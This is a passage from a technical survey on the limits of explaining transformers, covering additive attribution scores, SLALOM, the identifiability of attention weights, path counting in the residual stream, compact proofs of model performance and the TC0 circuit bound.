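4. The residual stream at the last position holds the same vector in all three texts and receives the same addition. The MLP therefore has the same input each time, and the output never changes.

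An additive model with a score of 1.5 would have to output $b + 1.5$, $b + 3$ and $b + 4.5$ for the three texts. Extra heads don't help, because each returns the same vector for all three texts. Extra layers don't help either, because every position still holds the same vector after the first layer, so the same argument applies to each later layer.

The reasoning behind the proposition rules out good approximations as well as exact equality. Suppose such a transformer outputs 2.5 for any number of copies of "perfect" and −2.6 for any number of copies of "worst". If scores do not depend on position, they must be close to zero, or their total would drift away from these constants as copies are added. But with scores close to zero, the totals for a single "perfect" and a single "worst" are nearly the same. For texts of up to 30 words, any such explanation has a largest error of at least 2.39.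 An explanation that ignores the text and always answers −0.05 does only slightly worse, with an error of 2.55 on these texts. No budget can overcome this bound, because the explanation language already allows a separate score for every word in the vocabulary.

### How real transformers can count

The premise is less secure because many transformers put a special start token in front of every text. Leemann and colleagues treat it as an ordinary token, so their repeated texts don't have one. If the start token gets the same attention score as each word, its weight is 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4 for one, two or three copies of "perfect", so the head's output depends on the number of copies. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) uses a start token in this way to build transformers that count.

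A start token also makes additive models possible. If one head attends equally to $n$ words and a start token with score zero, it can output both the total score divided by $n+1$ and the number $1/(n+1)$. The MLP then has to divide the first by the second to get the total. But *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) proves that an MLP with ReLU neurons needs a width proportional to $n$ to invert $1/x$ accurately enough to distinguish all counts up to $n$.

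Leemann and colleagues consider a similar objection about position embeddings, which could also reveal a text's length. They reply that the MLP would have to undo the softmax for every possible text, and that the number of texts grows exponentially with length, far beyond the capacity of a realistic MLP. But all texts of the same length share one divisor, so the MLP doesn't need a separate entry for each text, and a width proportional to the maximum length is enough.

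The start token matters in small trained models. In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) trained one-layer models to report how often each token occurs in a sequence of 10 tokens drawn from an alphabet of 32. With softmax and no start token, accuracy came close to 100% only when the MLP had more neurons than the alphabet had tokens. With a start token, one neuron is enough in theory, and a trained model with two neurons reached 99.9%. One neuron is also enough without softmax, so the obstacle is the normalisation, not attention itself. Models can also learn a substitute for the start token. In *Contextual Counting* (2024), a model without one used the closing brackets in its input instead, and then failed on inputs with a different number of bracketed regions.

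The proof also requires texts of different lengths. If every text has 20 tokens, the sum of the scores is 20 times their average, and a head with equal weights can compute that average. Some attribution methods replace a word with a mask token instead of deleting it, which keeps the length the same, so the theorem in this form does not apply to them.

### What trained classifiers do

Leemann and colleagues also tested ordinary models with position embeddings. They generated texts from ten words with known scores, such as 1.5 for "perfect", drew positive and negative labels from the resulting log odds, and trained classifiers on them. When they then tested the classifiers on increasingly long runs of "perfect", the outputs of simple two-layer networks rose roughly in line with the true total score. Those of GPT-2, BERT (an older Google model that reads a whole text at once) and its smaller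 version DistilBERT stayed almost constant, however many layers the models had.

This is evidence about what training finds, not what a transformer can represent. The training texts averaged 15 words, and most had between 10 and 20, so a model could do nearly as well by treating every text as if it had 15. Texts that only repeated the word "perfect" were also very different from anything in the training data, though the simple networks handled them.

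One of their examples shows a second way in which fixed scores fail. A four-layer BERT gave 2.5 for both "perfect" and "perfect perfect", −2.6 for "worst", and −2.5 for "worst worst". Scores that depend on position can match all four outputs if the scores for the second word are close to zero. But they then predict −2.6 for "worst perfect", whereas BERT gave 0.0, close to the average of its outputs for the two words alone.

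However, the most popular methods don't use fixed scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and others share the surrogate

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if token $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. The scores $\phi_i$ belong to a single text, and the method computes new ones for the next. For "worst perfect", an offset of −0.1 and scores of −2.5 and 2.6 match BERT exactly on the full text and on each word alone. The theorem rules out one set of scores for all texts, but it does not show that scores made for one text are inaccurate on that text and its shortened versions. Whether they are is an empirical matter.

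### Two scores per token

Leemann and colleagues offer their own way round the bound. Their surrogate, SLALOM (softmax-linked additive log odds model), gives each token a value $v$ and an importance $s$:

$$F(t_1,\dots,t_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(s(t_i))}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(s(t_j))}.$$

A token's value is the output when the token stands alone, and its importance determines how much it counts alongside other tokens. If "perfect" has a value of 2.5, "worst" has a value of −2.6 and they are equally important, SLALOM predicts 2.5 for any number of copies of "perfect" and −0.05 for "worst perfect". Both predictions are close to BERT's outputs. In a real review, the word "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so it hardly affected the average.

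A transformer can compute any SLALOM exactly, and if a model is a SLALOM, a researcher can recover its scores from its outputs. Running the model on each token alone gives the token values, and running it on pairs gives the importances. For example, if "good" alone gives 2, "the" alone gives 0 and "the good" gives 1.5, "good" must have a weight of 0.75. That is three times the weight of "the", so their importances differ by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. For a vocabulary of $m$ tokens, this takes $2m-1$ runs. Small errors make this exact method unstable, so Leemann and colleagues instead fit the scores to thousands of sampled texts.

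The second score improved accuracy more for some models than for others. In one-layer models trained on the ten-word data, replacing one fixed score per word with SLALOM cut the mean squared error in the log odds from 0.26 to 0.07 for BERT, but only from 0.20 to 0.17 for GPT-2. On real reviews, the researchers deleted up to ten tokens and used each explanation to predict the change in output. SLALOM's error was up to 70% lower than the next best method's. Some gain was expected because SLALOM has twice as many numbers per token as its rivals. The extra numbers alone do not explain the gain, however, because an additive model with 15 times as many parameters as SLALOM did worse on the ten-word data. SHAP did just as well as SLALOM on a standard test that depends only on how an explanation ranks the words.

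SLALOM is still a simple surrogate. It gives "good" the same two scores after "not" as after "very", and Leemann and colleagues note that it does not cover the meaning of phrases. But it shows that the bound is narrow, because the proof no longer applies once each token has one extra number, and the result is still short and easy to read.

### Networks that average and networks that add

Averaging discards the number of inputs, whether or not a network uses attention. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) shows this for graph networks, in which each node combines vectors from its neighbours. If the node takes their mean, the result depends only on the proportions of the different kinds of neighbour, so two red neighbours and two green ones give the same result as one of each. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024)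 shows that attention without position information or a causal mask cannot distinguish "10" from "1100" for the same reason. According to *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026), a mean cannot preserve the number of neighbours however they are encoded, but a sum can.

Averaging can lose information that a task depends on. Xu and colleagues classified graphs of Reddit discussions in which every node started with the same vector. On a two-class task, networks that averaged these vectors scored 50.0%, no better than chance, while networks that summed them scored up to 92.4%. When they gave each node its number of neighbours as an input, accuracy with averaging rose to 71.2%. This input supplies the count that averaging removes, roughly as a start token does for a transformer.

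Recurrent networks can add. The table shows what different layers return after one, two and three copies of a token whose value is 1.

| Layer | One copy | Two copies | Three copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax attention without a start token, or a mean over neighbours | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Softmax attention with a start token of value 0 and equal scores | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| GRU that keeps half of its state at each step | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
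| State-space layer that keeps 90% of its state | 1 | 1.9 | 2.71 |
| LSTM with its gates fully open, or a sum over neighbours | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The GRU (gated recurrent unit) is a simpler relative of the LSTM. Its new state is a weighted average of the old state and the new content, so it stays between −1 and 1. The exact theorem does not apply to the GRU, because its state starts at zero and changes a little with each copy, but in the example above the tenth copy adds less than 0.001. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, trained an LSTM and a GRU to recognise a run of *a*'s followed by an equally long run of *b*'s, using runs of up to 100. The LSTM was reliable up to 256, and its state contained a visible counter. The GRU accepted strings with one *b* too many once the runs were longer than 38.

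Averaging therefore does better on specificity than input-dependent routing did, because it separates an idealised transformer from the LSTM and from Mamba, though not from graph networks that take means. This specificity comes from the idealised model, so a start token removes it. Some evidence also suggests that SLALOM suits transformers better than Mamba. Leemann and colleagues tested how well its importance scores picked out the words that people had marked as relevant in restaurant reviews. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the scores reached 0.71 for a 7-billion-parameter transformer but only 0.44 for Mamba. However, this compares two models on one dataset, and the words people mark need not be the ones a model uses.

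### Many attention patterns, one output

Another kind of post-hoc explanation treats attention weights as importance scores for tokens. In 2019 Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that this is a mistake, since very different weights can lead to the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that attention may still be one explanation among several. Naim and Asher (2024) point out in *On explaining with attention matrices* that both teams used attention-based models that were not full transformers.

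Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, gave the argument a mathematical form. They call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them, and they proved that this fails for long texts. Write $r_j = W_O W_V h_j$ for what position $j$ contributes, so that the head's output is $\sum_j a_j r_j$. Now change each weight $a_j$ by some amount $\delta_j$. The output stays the same, and the weights still add up to 1, if

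$$\sum_j \delta_j r_j = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j \delta_j = 0.$$

Suppose there are 1,000 tokens and the value vectors have 64 entries, a common size. The first condition gives at most 64 equations in the 1,000 unknowns, and the second adds one more. At least 1,000 − 64 − 1 = 935 independent changes to the weights therefore leave the output the same. The new weights must also be non-negative, but softmax makes every original weight positive, so any of these changes is allowed if it is small enough. If a head puts practically all its weight on one token, however, the other weights may be too close to zero to reduce.

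In a smaller case, three tokens contribute the numbers 1, −1 and 0 with weights 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, so the output is 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85. The weights 0.85, 0 and 0.15 give the same output, even though the third token has three times as much weight and the second has none.

The premise is true of real transformers, since prompts often run to thousands of tokens. But Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, found a gap in the argument. A head has to compute its weights from queries and keys, and if these have only 64 entries, it cannot produce many patterns. For film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, they built 1,000 alternative sets of weights per review that gave the same output as the original, and the head could not have produced any of them. They still conclude that weights can be ambiguous, but less often than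 Brunner and colleagues suggest. The ambiguity also depends on the size of the value vectors, which engineers can change. Giving these vectors 512 entries removed much of it. In a test on film reviews, the weights were then identifiable up to about 380 tokens, and accuracy on ten text-classification datasets did not fall overall.

### Choosing one pattern

Brunner and colleagues deal with the ambiguity by removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and they call the rest effective attention. In the three-token example, it is 0.425, −0.425 and 0. These numbers again give 0.85, and the third token, which contributes nothing, now has no weight. But they add up to 0 and one is negative, so they are no longer the weights of an average.

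In BERT, effective attention equals ordinary attention for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, and the two diverge as texts get longer. BERT's middle layers appear to attend strongly to the tokens that separate sentences, but this pattern disappears in effective attention, which suggests that it doesn't affect the output.

Naim and Asher object that negative weights are hard to interpret. They propose a variant, efficient attention, whose weights still sum to 1 and are unique for a given output. In their tests, pairs of very different attention patterns that led to the same prediction had the same efficient attention, and replacing one efficient pattern with another shifted the predictions. They also offer a proof that efficient attention never contains negative weights, but the three-token example, whose efficient attention is about 0.758, −0.092 and 0.333, is a counterexample. The method restores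 identifiability, but its weights don't always form an average, and in this example it gives a third of the weight to the token that contributes nothing.

### Why the causal explanation survives

Brunner's theorem is about inferring a head's attention weights from its output. A researcher with access to the model can calculate every weight directly from the queries and keys, even when the output does not determine the weights.

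Even without the queries and keys, an intervention can distinguish attention patterns that give the same output. In the three-token example, changing the third token's contribution from 0 to 1 while holding the weights fixed raises the output to 0.90 with the original weights and to 1.00 with the alternative weights. Attention weights can also help predict the effect of interventions on the input. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) feeds the weights of individual heads to a surrogate, which learns to predict how removing part of the text changes a model's output.

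The theorem is also not specific to transformers, because it comes from counting unknowns and equations. By the same count, Mamba's hidden attention is more ambiguous than a transformer's attention. Each channel of a Mamba layer outputs a single number per position, so 1,000 hidden weights have to satisfy only one equation and can be changed in at least 999 independent ways without changing the output. The same is true of each entry in an LSTM's state.

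The theorem about additive models does not limit causal explanation either. Its proof traces a repeated word through the keys, the softmax, the average and the MLP, and shows at each step why another copy makes no difference. This is a causal explanation of the behaviour that fixed scores cannot capture, and an experimenter can test the explanation by adding a start token or removing the softmax.

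## The residual stream and composition across layers

Routing and averaging both happen within a single attention head. A model has many heads in many layers, and one head's output can change the input to every head in later layers. If an explanation had to follow each chain of influence separately, its length would grow exponentially with the number of layers. Unlike the theorems about softmax averages, this growth would limit causal explanation.

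### How one head reads what another wrote

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out how heads interact in small transformers that have attention layers but no MLPs. The residual-stream vector is the token's original vector plus everything that earlier layers wrote at that position, and a later head multiplies this sum by its matrices. Multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each part and adding the products, so each earlier output contributes separately to the result.

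Suppose one head writes through the matrix $W_O^{(1)}$ and a later head computes its keys with $W_K^{(2)}$. The product $W_K^{(2)} W_O^{(1)}$ then acts as a direct connection between the two heads, however many layers lie between them. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights.

Two heads can also operate independently. The residual stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions and a head often uses only 64 or 128 of them, so heads can write to separate parts of the stream. When two heads do interact, the earlier head's output enters the later head's queries, keys or values. Queries and keys determine where the later head attends, while values determine what it moves. Induction works through the keys, which pick up the word that the earlier head copied. When the interaction is through values, the pair behaves like one additional head. For example, if both heads attend to the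 previous token, together they fetch information from two tokens back.

### Counting the paths

Once the attention patterns are frozen, every head is a linear map. Write $T_{k,h}$ for the map that head $h$ in layer $k$ applies to the whole residual stream, and $I$ for the map that leaves the stream unchanged. An attention-only model with $L$ layers then computes

$$H_L = \Big(I + \sum_h T_{L,h}\Big) \cdots \Big(I + \sum_h T_{2,h}\Big)\Big(I + \sum_h T_{1,h}\Big) H_0 .$$

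Multiplying out the brackets turns this product into a sum. Each term takes one item from every bracket, either a head or the $I$ that skips the layer, and so is a path from input to output. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives 13 choices per layer and $13^{12}$ paths, or about $2.3 \times 10^{13}$. Examining each path for one second would take more than 700,000 years.

The frozen attention patterns can also be expanded into paths. An attention score in the last layer is the product of a query and a key, each a sum over $13^{11}$ paths, so the score is a sum over about $3.2 \times 10^{24}$ pairs of paths.

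The exponential number of paths limits only explanations that list the paths one by one, so it doesn't support the candidate bound, which says that no explanation of manageable length exists. In a model with two layers of two heads, let the stream be a single number that starts at 1. The heads in the first layer multiply what they read by 0.5 and 0.2, and those in the second by 0.1 and 0.3. The nine paths contribute 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.05, 0.15, 0.02 and 0.06, which add up to 2.38. Calculating layer by layer gives the same answer, since (1 + 0.5 + 0.2) × (1 + 0.1 + 0.3) = 1.7 × 1.4 = 2.38. For the model with 12 layers, this takes 156 terms (144 heads and 12 skips) instead of $2.3 \times 10^{13}$.

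Researchers can find out which groups of paths matter, even though a total does not show this. Elhage and colleagues group paths by the number of heads they pass through. They record the attention patterns, then run the model repeatedly with those patterns fixed, each time feeding in the head outputs saved from the previous run. Each extra run adds paths one head longer, and the change in the model's error shows how much those paths contribute. In the example above, the groups contribute 1, 1.1 and 0.28. In the larger model, one additional run covers all 9,504 paths through exactly two heads. In a two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found that paths through two heads made little difference, but they expect such paths to matter more in larger models.

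The premise also fails for complete transformers, because MLPs are not linear. For example, ReLU(3 − 2) is 1, but ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) is 3. An MLP's output is therefore not a sum of separate contributions from the paths that feed into it. MLPs hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so the exact expansion covers only part of the computation.

### Image networks with more paths

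Residual connections came from other architectures. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied image classifiers in which each module adds its output to its input. Data can go through a module or skip it, so a network of $L$ modules has $2^L$ paths. Their main example has 54 modules and about $1.8 \times 10^{16}$ paths, far more than the 12-layer transformer has.

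Deleting a module removes half of these paths, but when Veit and colleagues deleted single modules, accuracy did not noticeably change for most of them. In an ordinary network without residual connections, deleting any one layer reduced accuracy to chance. Deleting ten modules left only about a thousandth of the paths, yet the residual network still classified roughly 80% of images correctly. The number of paths is therefore a poor measure of how much there is to explain. Veit and colleagues also note that even ordinary networks have many paths when counted neuron by neuron; three layers of 1,000 neurons each have a billion.

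A transformer's residual stream is linear, whereas many image networks apply nonlinear functions to the stream itself or whenever a layer reads from it. Elhage and colleagues describe a completely linear stream as very unusual. But linearity makes explanation easier, because it lets researchers separate the contributions of different heads. Mamba models also add each block's output to a residual stream.

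### What one attention layer cannot look up

Composition supports much stronger theorems about what a transformer can compute. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, consider a prompt that lists $n$ people's mothers and $n$ people's professions, and then asks for the profession of John's mother. They prove that a single attention layer cannot answer all such questions if

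$$H(d+1)p < n \log_2 n,$$

where $H$ is the number of heads, $d$ the number of entries in a head's output and $p$ the number of bits per entry. The proof imagines three people who share the work of the layer.

1. Faye holds the list of professions, Grace holds the list of mothers, and Xavier holds the question. Faye and Grace know the question but cannot talk to each other.
2. A head's output at the question is a weighted average. Faye can add up her tokens' part of the numerator and of the denominator and send both to Xavier. This takes $d+1$ numbers per head, or $H(d+1)p$ bits in all.
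3. Grace can tell Xavier that John's mother is Helen. But Faye doesn't know this, so her message must work for every possible mother.
4. There are $n^n$ possible lists of professions, and it takes $n \log_2 n$ bits to distinguish them all. With fewer bits, two different lists produce the same message, and Xavier gives a wrong answer for at least one of them.

A layer with 12 heads, 64 entries per head and 16-bit numbers can pass on 12,480 bits, so the bound applies once there are about 1,220 people. For 10,000 people, Peng and colleagues' error formula implies that the layer gets at least 30% of answers wrong, averaged over all possible lists and questions. The limit depends on the form of attention, and *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) describes a modified mechanism to which it does not apply.

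Real models have more than one layer. In a second layer, the question's position can already hold "Helen" and look up her profession.

### Several layers, without a conjecture

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers. Their task starts from a value $i_0$ and applies a series of lookup tables $z_1, \dots, z_L$:

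$$i_1 = z_1(i_0), \qquad i_{\ell+1} = z_{\ell+1}(w_\ell, i_\ell).$$

The numbers $w_\ell$ come from a query at the end of the prompt. For example, the tables might give a person's employer, then the employer's accountant in a certain year, then the accountant's home town in another year, with the query supplying the years. The tables appear in the reverse of the order in which they are needed. Because a token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, the tokens in a table have no access to the result that the model will look up in it.

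Chen and colleagues prove that an $L$-layer transformer cannot solve this task on prompts of $n$ tokens if

$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}} .$$

With one more layer, the model size required for the task grows only as a power of $\log n$. The first layer can gather the starting value and the query in one place, and each later layer can perform one lookup. A one-layer transformer can also solve the task if it writes out the intermediate results.

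Earlier limits on transformers with several layers relied on unproved conjectures about what certain classes of circuits cannot compute. Chen and colleagues avoid these conjectures by counting bits, as Peng and colleagues did. They allow unlimited computation within each block of text and restrict only the messages between blocks. After each layer, they find a large set of possible tables that all produce exactly the same messages to the later part of the text. After $L$ layers, the last position still receives the same information for many versions of the final table, although these versions require different answers.

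This argument depends on the rule that tokens cannot attend to later ones. Without that rule, a transformer can solve the task with a number of layers proportional to $\log L$. Proving a similar bound for transformers without the rule would settle long-open problems in circuit complexity.

The theorem holds for real models but gives no bound for prompts of realistic length. For two layers the exponent is 1/256. With 12 heads, 64 entries per head and 16-bit numbers, $Hdp$ is 12,288, so the theorem applies only to prompts of about $10^{1047}$ tokens or more. The task is also more complicated than a plain chain of lookups. According to *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), proving bounds for plain chains in models with several layers still requires either restricting attention or assuming a conjecture.

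Other architectures face the same kind of limit. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) proves that a state-space model with $L$ layers can compose $L+3$ functions on $N$ items only if $d^2p$ is at least proportional to $N/L^3$, where $d$ is the size of its state. For a fixed number of layers, this requirement grows in proportion to $N$, much faster than Chen and colleagues' bound for transformers. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) extends their method to hybrids. It shows that models with $L-1$ softmax layers of limited size cannot compose $L$ functions, even with $2^{3L^2}$ layers of linear attention (a recurrent form that needs less computation) after each softmax layer. Transformers have an advantage on some other tasks. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes an averaging task for which the required size grows logarithmically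 with input length in transformers but polynomially in recurrent and feed-forward networks.

### From computing to explaining

None of these theorems implies that a model is hard to explain. If a transformer fails at composition because too few bits reach the last position, that is a causal explanation of the failure. A transformer that succeeds may do so by one lookup per layer, which is easy to describe and to test by intervention.

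An explanation bound needs a further premise about the explanation language. Suppose a model with $L+1$ layers solves the task of composing $L$ functions, and the only explanations allowed are surrogates with $L$ layers. Chen and colleagues' theorem then implies that no surrogate with $Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}}$ matches the model on every input. This explanation bound requires no conjecture, but allowing only surrogates excludes the sentence "look up each result in the next table", which explains the model's behaviour exactly. Extending the bound to such sentences would require showing that a useful explanation can't describe more successive steps than a shallow transformer can carry out, yet people often write instructions with many steps.

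### Measuring the cost of an explanation

Composition may still make explanations long in practice. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured this length by turning explanations into proofs that a model reaches at least a certain accuracy. Running the model on every input gives an exact but very long proof. Someone who understands the mechanism should be able to skip most of that work, so the length of the proof serves as the length of the explanation, and the gap between the proven and the true accuracy serves as its error. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents this as a test for any causal explanation.

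Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers on Max-of-K, a task in which the model reads $K$ numbers and outputs the largest. Their main experiment used four numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one layer, one head and no MLP, and they applied 102 proof strategies to the models. All the models worked in much the same way. Raising a number by 1 multiplied its attention weight by about 3.4, so the head attended mostly to the largest number and copied it to the output.

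The table gives the average accuracy that some of these strategies proved, and the approximate number of arithmetic operations they needed.

| Proof strategy | Operations | Proven accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the simple structure of the attention scores | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
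| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The first shortcut works because softmax takes averages, so a model that is right on certain simple sequences must also be right on mixtures of them. This made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowered the proven accuracy by another 25 points. Some short proofs gave bounds close to zero. Among proofs of a given type, the bound was tighter for models that fitted the simplified description of attention more closely.

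Much of the loss came from accumulated errors. Where the explanation is only approximate, a proof has to assume the worst about the remainder. When Gross and colleagues approximated the matrices behind the attention scores one at a time, the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They speculate that there is often no short, readable reason why small errors in a network don't accumulate. Proving this would limit one kind of explanation, the kind that must guarantee accuracy. However, 102 strategies don't rule out a better one, and the problem arises whenever matrices are multiplied, with or without attention.

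Later work extended the method to other small networks. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained an MLP in a transformer that adds numbers modulo 59. Each neuron contributes the area of one thin rectangle to an approximate integral. This explanation let them prove a meaningful limit on the MLP's error without running it on every pair of numbers. Attention in this model was constant, however. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks with no attention at all, which learned to combine permutations of five objects. Their proofs ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Two earlier published explanations of such networks gave no useful guarantee.

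In all these cases, researchers had to design the proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines an automatic procedure based on a crosscoder, a surrogate that describes all layers with one shared set of features. If the error before layer $l$ is at most $\varepsilon_{l-1}$, the error after it is at most

$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l ,$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs and $\delta_l$ is the new error at that layer. If every $K_l$ were 3, an early error could grow 59,049-fold over ten layers. For a small language model that writes children's stories, the procedure gave useful bounds within a single MLP layer but none for the whole model.

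Gross and colleagues suggested estimating typical errors where worst-case proofs fail. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does something close to this for MLPs with random weights. Its method uses the weights to calculate the approximate mean, spread and higher-order statistics of the neurons' values, layer by layer, without running any inputs through the network. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, its best estimates of the average output were more accurate than sampling with the same amount of compute, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Errors across layers therefore need not ruin an estimate, but the method gives no guarantee for an individual network, and random networks lack the structure that training produces.

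Trained networks can be hard to explain even when they are tiny. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. According to *AlgZoo*, the field does not seem close to fully understanding these models. A transformer this small has room for only a few heads, so the number of paths cannot be what makes it hard to explain.

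## How transformers come to lie in the class TC0

Chen and colleagues' bound on composition is hard to extend because of open problems in circuit complexity, the study of how many logic gates a computation needs and how many must work one after another. This field also produced the best-known limit on transformers, which is that a model with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called TC0.

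### Circuits, size and depth

A Boolean circuit passes input bits through gates, without loops, to an output. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so a problem with inputs of any length needs a circuit family, with one circuit for each length $n$. Theorists ask how size and depth grow with $n$.

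A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least $k$ of its inputs are 1. Some threshold gates instead output 1 if at most $k$ are. One gate of the first kind with $k = 51$ computes the majority of 101 bits. A circuit with three levels can compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s is odd. For 100 bits, the first level has two gates for each odd $k$ up to 99, one that tests for at least $k$ ones and one that tests for at most $k$. An AND gate for each pair outputs 1 if there are exactly $k$ ones, and an OR gate combines the 50 results. The circuit has 100 + 50 + 1 = 151 gates. Longer inputs require more gates in the first two levels, but the circuit still has three levels.

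Parity is much harder to compute with only AND, OR and NOT gates. A circuit that checks separately for each input pattern with an odd number of 1s needs $2^{99}$ AND gates for 100 bits. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in the 1980s that no family of fixed-depth circuits can compute the parity of $n$ bits with polynomially many such gates, meaning at most $n^c$ for some constant $c$.

| Class | Gates | Depth | Example |
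| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AC0 | AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs | Constant | Adding two numbers |
| TC0 | The same and threshold gates | Constant | Majority, parity, multiplication |
| NC1 | AND, OR and NOT, with at most two inputs | Proportional to $\log n$ | Evaluating a logical formula |
| P | The same | Polynomial | Evaluating any given circuit |

All four classes allow only polynomially many gates, and each contains the ones above it. NC1 contains TC0 because a tree of two-input gates with logarithmic depth can count its inputs and so replace a threshold gate. AC0 is smaller than TC0 because it cannot compute parity, but nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than NC1, or even than P. *Compressed Subsequence Checking is PSPACE-complete* (2026) describes majority as the canonical complete problem for TC0, meaning that every other problem in the class reduces to it.

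Without a further condition, a circuit family could solve problems that no computer can. For example, the circuit for length $n$ could ignore its input and output 1 if the $n$-th computer program eventually halts. Each circuit is trivial, but no algorithm can construct them all. Theorists exclude such families by requiring uniformity, which means that one simple program must produce the circuit for every length. In the logspace version, the program may use memory proportional to $\log n$. In the stricter DLOGTIME version, it must compute any detail of the circuit's wiring in time proportional to $\log n$.

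### From a transformer to a circuit

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) showed in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* how to build a threshold circuit that simulates a transformer. They assumed that each vector in the model has at most $c \log_2 n$ bits for a text of $n$ tokens, which is enough to record a position in the text but not to store the whole text.

1. *Turn small functions into tables.* A function of $c \log n$ bits has only $2^{c \log n} = n^c$ possible inputs. The circuit has an AND gate to recognise each of them, and an OR gate for each output bit that collects the inputs for which the bit is 1. Including NOT gates, the depth is 3. For 1,024 tokens and 20-bit vectors, the table has $2^{20} = 1{,}024^2$ rows, or about a million.
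2. *Compute the starting vectors.* Each depends only on a token and its position, so a table is enough.
3. *Compute the attention scores.* A score depends on two vectors, so its table has at most $n^{2c}$ rows. The circuit computes the scores for all pairs of positions at the same time.
4. *Add up the scores.* To normalise the weights, the circuit needs the sum of $n$ numbers, which together have too many bits for a table. Threshold gates can count the 1s in every binary column at once, much as in the parity circuit, and a fixed number of further levels combines the counts. Call the depth of this addition $d_\oplus$.
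5. *Compute the weighted average.* Tables divide each score by the total and multiply the result by the vector at that position. A second addition circuit sums over positions.
6. *Finish the layer.* One more table takes the outputs of the heads and the old vector and returns the new one. It covers the MLP and the residual connection.

Each layer uses tables three times and addition twice, which adds $9 + 2d_\oplus$ to the depth. A transformer with $d$ layers therefore becomes a circuit of depth

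$$3 + (9 + 2d_\oplus)\,d .$$

For 12 layers the depth is $111 + 24d_\oplus$, whether the text has ten tokens or a million.

The circuit's size is polynomial in the length of the text but can be very large. A vector with 768 entries of 16 bits has 12,288 bits, so a table with a row for each possible vector has about $10^{3699}$ rows. An engineer would use ordinary adders and multipliers instead, but the theorem only concerns how size and depth grow with the length of the text.

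### What the proof assumes

The limit on bits keeps the tables small, because a table would need $2^n$ rows if each vector had $n$ bits. The fixed number of layers keeps the depth constant. Merrill and Sabharwal also assume that a program can compute each of the model's basic functions in little memory, but they need this only to make the circuits uniform. The theorem covers a single pass through the model, so it does not apply to chain of thought, where the model reads back text it has written.

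The proof assumes little about attention. The score can be any function of two vectors that fits the limits on bits and memory, and it need not involve queries, keys or an exponential. Only the sums over positions require threshold gates. Earlier work that Merrill and Sabharwal discuss supports this reading by showing that transformers whose heads each attend to a single position stay within AC0 and cannot compute majority.

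TC0 is an upper limit, and Merrill and Sabharwal leave open whether transformers can solve every problem in the class unaided. They show that, for any fixed depth, a transformer can read a description of a threshold circuit of that depth, together with the circuit's input, and compute its output. LSTMs cannot do this, because an LSTM whose numbers have a fixed width has a fixed amount of memory, while the description may refer back to any number of earlier gates.

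### More bits, and exact arithmetic

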